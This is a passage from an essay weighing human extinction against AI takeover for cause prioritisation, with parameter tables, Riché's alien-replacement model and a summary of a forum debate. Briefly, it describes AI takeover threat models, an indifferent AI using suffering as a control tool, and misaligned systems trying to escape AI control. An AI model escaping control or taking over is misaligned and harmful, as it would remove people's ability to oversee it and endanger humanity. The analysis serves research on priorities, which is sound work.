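People who care about welfare regardless of who experiences it have the strongest reason to value successors. In *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that anyone who gives moral weight to cows and octopuses will struggle to exclude intelligent aliens without a kind of "planetism". He concedes that humans might produce more moral value from the same energy, which would be a less arbitrary reason to prefer them.

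Others are attached to *humanity* itself. They may care about human art and languages, or about continuing projects that earlier generations began. A successor might rediscover physics but would not be continuing our work. Some philosophers think extinction would be terrible because it might remove the only moral agents in the universe. A successor species could make up for that particular loss.

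Attachment to humanity can favour AI over a successor, because an AI trained on human writing might preserve our literature and some people might survive the takeover. If s is 0.3, x is 0.1 and t is 0.25, with r at 0.35 and a at 0.2, then F is about 0.12, so extinction is the worse outcome. People who value only human control would put t near zero.

The scale from 0 to 1 may not work for people who give priority to preventing suffering, because they may expect even a human future to be worse than an empty one. Successors would then make extinction worse, so evidence for convergence, which raises r, would have the opposite of its usual effect. DiGiovanni points out that beings with very different values from ours might create less of both what we want and what we fear. Tomasik adds that minds modelled on ours might suffer in more familiar ways. An indifferent AI could still cause great suffering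 if it created huge numbers of workers and pain was an efficient way to control them.

Finally, someone who cares only about *people alive now* places no value on a civilisation that arises after those people die. On this view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. If a takeover kills half of all people on average, as Greenblatt estimates, it is about half as bad as extinction, before counting what happens to the survivors.

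### Ranges for s, x and t

For impartial welfare, 0.6 to 1 seems a reasonable range for s. The low end multiplies 0.8, for values 80 per cent as good as ours, by the factor of 0.75 for a riskier AI transition. A range of 0.5 to 1 for x allows for the greater biological distance. Either could exceed 1, since human history is no guarantee that we are better than average.

Suppose that an AI takeover would bring a 20 per cent chance of a future 80 per cent as good as ours, a 75 per cent chance of a worthless one, and a 5 per cent chance of one as bad as ours is good. Then t, the expected value of the future after a takeover relative to ours, is 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11. If the bad future is five times as bad, t falls to −0.09. If instead there is a 50 per cent chance of the fairly good future and no chance of the bad one, t is 0.4.

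| What matters | s | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, whoever experiences it | 0.6 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.4 |
| Human culture and projects | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Preventing suffering | No fixed range | No fixed range | No fixed range |
| People alive now | 0 | 0 | At most about 0.5 |

In the last row, 1 means nobody dies in the catastrophe and 0 means everyone does. The ranges are judgements about averages, and a particular civilisation could fall far outside them. The estimate for t is the least certain, because even a small chance of an AI that creates vast suffering could outweigh all the good outcomes.

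## How far should the evidence move priorities?

Across the ranges for r, a, s, x and t, an AI takeover could be anything from somewhat less bad than extinction to more than twenty times as bad. The first four rows of the table are illustrative cases in which an AI-run future is 30 per cent as good as a human one. The last three rows use values from the ranges.

| Case | r | a | s | x | t | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover | Takeover ÷ extinction |
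|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence evolves easily; successors and aliens as good as humans | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| Intelligence evolves easily; successors and aliens much worse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| Intelligence was a fluke; successors and aliens as good as humans | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Intelligence was a fluke; successors and aliens much worse | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
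| Near the middle of every range | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| Values that make extinction look worst | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Values that make takeover look worst | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.045 | 1.10 | 24 |

If intelligence evolves easily and other civilisations are as good as ours, takeover is 2.8 times as bad as extinction. If they are only 30 per cent as good, extinction is slightly worse, because they would do no better with the future than the AI and might never appear. If intelligence rarely evolves, extinction is worse in both cases, because another civilisation would be unlikely to replace us.

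An r of 0.02 is far below the range of 0.2 to 0.55, so only someone nearly certain that human intelligence was a fluke should use it.

Collapse is much less bad than takeover in every row. If the chance of recovery and the value of the recovered future are both 0.9, collapse loses between 0.09 and 0.19.

### Which unknown matters most

The gap between the two losses, F − t, is about 0.37 near the middle of the ranges. Moving t from the bottom of its range to the top changes the gap by 0.50. The same move changes it by 0.41 for a, 0.16 for x, 0.15 for r and 0.14 for s.

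The value of an AI-run future and the share of space that aliens would settle therefore each matter about three times as much as the chance of a successor on Earth. Studies of crows and early humans provide almost no evidence about either. Much of the disagreement about the value of an AI-run future is philosophical, so discoveries about animals would not resolve it.

No single change within these ranges reverses the ranking of the two catastrophes, but two together can. For example, if a is 0.05 and t is 0.4, extinction becomes the worse outcome.

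### The size of a realistic update

In an earlier example, good evidence of convergence raised r from 0.35 to 0.43. If a is 0.5 and successors and aliens are as good as humans, this lowers the loss from extinction from about 0.33 to 0.29. The loss from a lasting takeover stays the same, so if t is 0.3, takeover goes from 2.2 to 2.5 times as bad as extinction.

When s and x are both 1, the loss from extinction is (1 − r)(1 − a), so this update removes about an eighth of the loss whatever the value of a. That could change which of two projects looks better if they were about equal before. Otherwise it will rarely matter, because few estimates in this field are that precise.

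Learning the value of r would matter much more. With a still at 0.5, the loss from extinction would fall to 0.05 if we learned that r was 0.9, and rise to 0.49 if we learned that it was 0.02. The animal studies don't come close to settling the value of r, because they mostly concern problem-solving, and the most likely obstacle is cumulative culture.

The update matters even less for catastrophes that AI causes. Most of these would end in a takeover or leave human survivors, so in the more plausible earlier examples the average loss changed by only 7 to 14 per cent as much as F did. Raising F by 0.04 would lower that average by less than 0.01.

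### Riché's model of four kinds of work

In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming*, Riché models how replacement by aliens would change the value of different kinds of work. Let v be the chance that a civilisation from Earth spreads through space, and let q be the chance that it is aligned if it does. An aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. If nobody spreads from Earth, aliens use the space and produce a value of C. The expected total is

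v·q + (1 − v)·C.

Riché sets C at 75 per cent of q, the average value of a spacefaring civilisation from Earth. This figure combines the estimate that aliens would recover 84 per cent of the resources with a guess that they would use them 90 per cent as well as that civilisation would.

In this model, an aligned AI always spreads through space, and a misaligned one does so half the time. The chance of alignment is 50 per cent in the optimistic scenario, which makes v 0.75, q about 0.67 and C 0.5. It is 1 per cent in the pessimistic scenario. Riché also assumes that probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to change, so effort that moves a probability of 50 per cent by one percentage point would move a probability of 99 per cent by only about 0.04 points.

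The table shows the value of each kind of work as a percentage of the value of alignment work in the same scenario.

| Kind of work | Optimistic, no replacement | Optimistic, 75% replacement | Pessimistic, no replacement | Pessimistic, 75% replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing nuclear and biological extinction risk | 56 | 14 | 26 | 6 |
| Making a misaligned AI less likely to settle space | 0 | 56 | 0 | 19 |
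| Making a spacefaring civilisation more likely to be aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dividing effort equally between survival and alignment | 78 | 57 | 63 | 53 |

At 75 per cent replacement, reducing nuclear and biological risk loses about three quarters of its value. In the optimistic scenario, the gain from a civilisation existing falls from 0.67 to 0.17, because aliens would produce 0.5 anyway. Alignment work keeps its value because it turns a worthless civilisation into a good one whether or not aliens exist. Keeping a misaligned AI out of space is valuable if aliens would use that space well, but not if it would stay empty.

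The three-quarters fall follows directly from the assumption of 75 per cent replacement, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. If F were 0.52, near the middle of the ranges, work on nuclear and biological risk would instead lose about half its value. Riché's figure covers only replacement by aliens. Adding a 35 per cent chance of an equally good successor on Earth would reduce the extinction loss from 0.25 to 0.16.

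The possibility that a successor could evolve on Earth does not strengthen the case for keeping a misaligned AI out of space, because an AI that stayed on Earth would still block that successor. Work to keep the AI out of space benefits only aliens, and if they would settle just 5 per cent of the space, its value would be about a fifteenth of Riché's estimate. Someone persuaded by the evolutionary evidence but doubtful about aliens should therefore give this work little weight.

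The comparison between kinds of work also depends on how Riché's model converts effort into results. The model adjusts for how hard it is to change a conditional probability, such as the chance that a misaligned AI settles space, but then measures the change in the overall outcome. If equal effort instead shifted the odds of each conditional probability by the same proportion, keeping a misaligned AI out of space would be worth about 38 per cent as much as alignment work in both scenarios, rather than 56 per cent in one and 19 per cent in the other.

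Riché speculates that replacement could even make some safety work harmful. AI control, for example, tries to stop misaligned systems from doing damage. The weak systems it would stop first are also the least able to spread through space after destroying humanity, so stopping them might allow a stronger system to destroy humanity later and then spread. Riché thinks control is unlikely to be harmful in this way. Developers could also use controlled systems for alignment research, and catching one trying to escape would warn people of the danger.

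When a reader asked whether the model requires a definition of alignment that is not centred on humans, Riché replied that the model is for people who value the future impartially. To be impartial, someone who values some things only because humans value them would also have to value other things only because aliens value them. People attached to human culture would use a replacement figure far below 75 per cent, and for them nuclear and biological work would keep most of its value.

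### From badness to priorities

A project is worth the loss it might prevent multiplied by how much it lowers the chance of that loss, so how much work a risk deserves depends on more than how bad the outcome would be. People who compare causes usually consider *importance* (here, the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss), *tractability* (how much of the problem extra effort would solve) and *neglectedness* (how little others are doing about it).

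Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent and the chance of an extinction that leaves no AI is 1 per cent. With losses near the middle of their ranges, 0.85 for takeover and 0.48 for extinction, takeover is about 18 times as important, because it is 10 times as likely and about 1.8 times as bad. Raising r from 0.35 to 0.43 would increase this ratio to about 19, whereas doubling the chance of extinction would cut it to about 9.

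Surveys give only a rough idea of these probabilities. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023 was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similar from advanced AI. A differently worded question produced a median of 10 per cent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many of them chose this work because they were already worried, so their median is probably higher than that of AI researchers.

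Neither survey separated a lasting takeover from an extinction that leaves no AI behind. But an AI able to defeat humanity would probably outlast it, so most of the risk that respondents estimated is likely to be takeover. This is a better reason to prioritize takeover than anything in the evolutionary record.

Grant data can illustrate how a change in badness might affect spending. By Riché's count, Open Philanthropy gave 4.0 per cent of its 2024 grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4 per cent to risks from advanced AI. Biosecurity therefore received about 18 per cent of the two combined. Suppose that split was right, and that each doubling of spending on a cause adds the same amount of good. Spending on each cause should then be proportional to its value.

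If convergence cut the value of biosecurity by an eighth, its share should fall from 18 to 16 per cent. If the value fell by three quarters, as in Riché's model, the share should fall to about 5 per cent. Both cuts are too large, because biosecurity also protects people from pandemics that would kill millions without threatening the species, and that benefit does not depend on r.

### The Existential Choices debate

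In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on whether additional work should go towards preventing "our extinction" or towards improving the futures in which we survive. "Our" covered all intelligent life from Earth, including AI, so most work on preventing AI takeover counted as improving the future. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* ignored this definition because they found it too far from the ordinary meaning.

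Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion as part of the debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. In it, MacAskill tried to clear up the confusion by dividing the work into four aims: ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. Preventing takeover mostly serves the last aim, while preventing a pandemic that kills everyone also serves the first, by an amount that depends on r.

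The participants disagreed about r. MacAskill thought a successor more likely than not if other mammals survived, but put the chance no higher than 90 per cent. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, citing Powell's work, found it plausible that cumulative technological culture would almost never evolve again. On that view, an engineered pandemic might be the main way Earth could permanently lose intelligent life. If a is 0.5 and everyone's future is equally good, the expected loss from extinction is 0.15 with an r of 0.7 and 0.49 with an r of 0.02. Mogensen should therefore care about three times as much as MacAskill about preventing such a pandemic for the sake of the long-term future.

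MacAskill estimated a 1 to 5 per cent chance that an event this century will kill humans and most other mammals, and that technological intelligence will never evolve again. This estimate and his later one of below 1 per cent already include the chance that no successor appears. If r is 0.35, the 1 to 5 per cent estimate implies a chance of about 1.5 to 8 per cent for the initial catastrophe.

Other estimates differed widely. One participant in the discussion put the chance of all intelligent life going extinct this century at much less than 1 per cent, because some AI would probably survive almost any disaster that AI caused. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, estimated a chance of about 90 per cent that a misaligned superintelligence will destroy the biosphere this century if nobody stops its development. If he is right, no successor species would evolve, so evidence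 from living animals would be irrelevant.

Voters disagreed more about tractability than about evolution. Several in the *Discussion Thread* preferred to work on preventing extinction because they doubted that anyone could predictably improve the distant future in other ways. Mogensen supported this doubt by arguing that extinction is permanent, while later events may undo a change in values or institutions. MacAskill replied that AI could soon make some institutions permanent, and he thought this more likely than extinction this century.

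The forum user OscarD suggested that because more people support preventing extinction, it is easier but also less neglected. MacAskill agreed, and thought that neglectedness mattered more. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Tremlett objected that departments use this value to compare ordinary safety projects and that it may mean little on such a scale.

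MacAskill's argument supports neglected work such as deciding who may settle other star systems. It gives less reason to favour takeover prevention over pandemic prevention, because both protect people alive today and could attract wide support. He pointed out that AI takeover had seemed almost impossible to work on ten years earlier, until research and new organisations changed this. Early pessimism about an unfamiliar problem is therefore weak evidence that nothing can be done.

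Voters also disagreed because of their moral views. Some cared mainly about preventing suffering and were unsure whether humanity's survival would reduce it. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, saw no value in creating future people for their own sake, so he thought preventing extinction would mainly benefit the billions who would otherwise die. The grantmaker Tyler John expected a spacefaring civilisation to achieve only a millionth of the possible value, so improving the future seemed far more important to him than preventing extinction. He still spent more resources on reducing extinction risk, partly because he didn't want to die in his thirties.

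jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, questioned whether the debate was useful at all. Few projects fall predictably on one side, jackva argued, because most work on existential risk both makes extinction less likely and makes the surviving future better. Publicly weighing extinction against other losses could also alienate potential allies. OscarD likewise struggled to think of important projects that the answer would change. More caution in building superintelligence, for instance, would reduce the chance of extinction and also the chance that a small group seizes power.

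Evidence about convergence should change very little for AI safety as a whole. It is most useful for judging projects that affect extinction without much affecting takeover. OscarD thought that work on asteroids and supervolcanoes, for example, would lose value if extinction mattered less, while work on the rights of digital minds would gain value. He was unsure about pandemics, because a severe one could destroy liberal democracies or frighten countries into cooperating.

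The organisers' closing post, *Best of*, showed the final vote as a picture but gave no tally. A count would be weak evidence about which side was right, because the voters were volunteers who interpreted the question in different ways.

### Why extinction is still worth preventing

MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that even a 90 per cent chance of replacement would leave human extinction a pressing concern. Such a chance reduces the long-run loss by at most a factor of ten, and the remaining loss can still be enormous. Forethought proposes that longtermists prioritise events where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Eliminating a 1 per cent risk of extinction would just meet that standard if a successor as good as humans were 90 per cent likely and aliens never came.

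Extinction may lose less than takeover, but that is no reason to cause or accept it. As long as F is below 1, extinction makes the long-term future worse. The scale also leaves out the deaths of eight billion people. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* asked why someone who expects a bad future should not try to make extinction more likely. Another answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. Those rules deserve particular weight here because F and t are guesses that could be badly wrong, and nobody could reverse extinction.

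Preventing a takeover also doesn't require tolerating a higher risk of extinction. Someone who considers takeover four times as bad as extinction has a reason to put more effort into preventing takeover, but should still oppose anything that might kill everyone.
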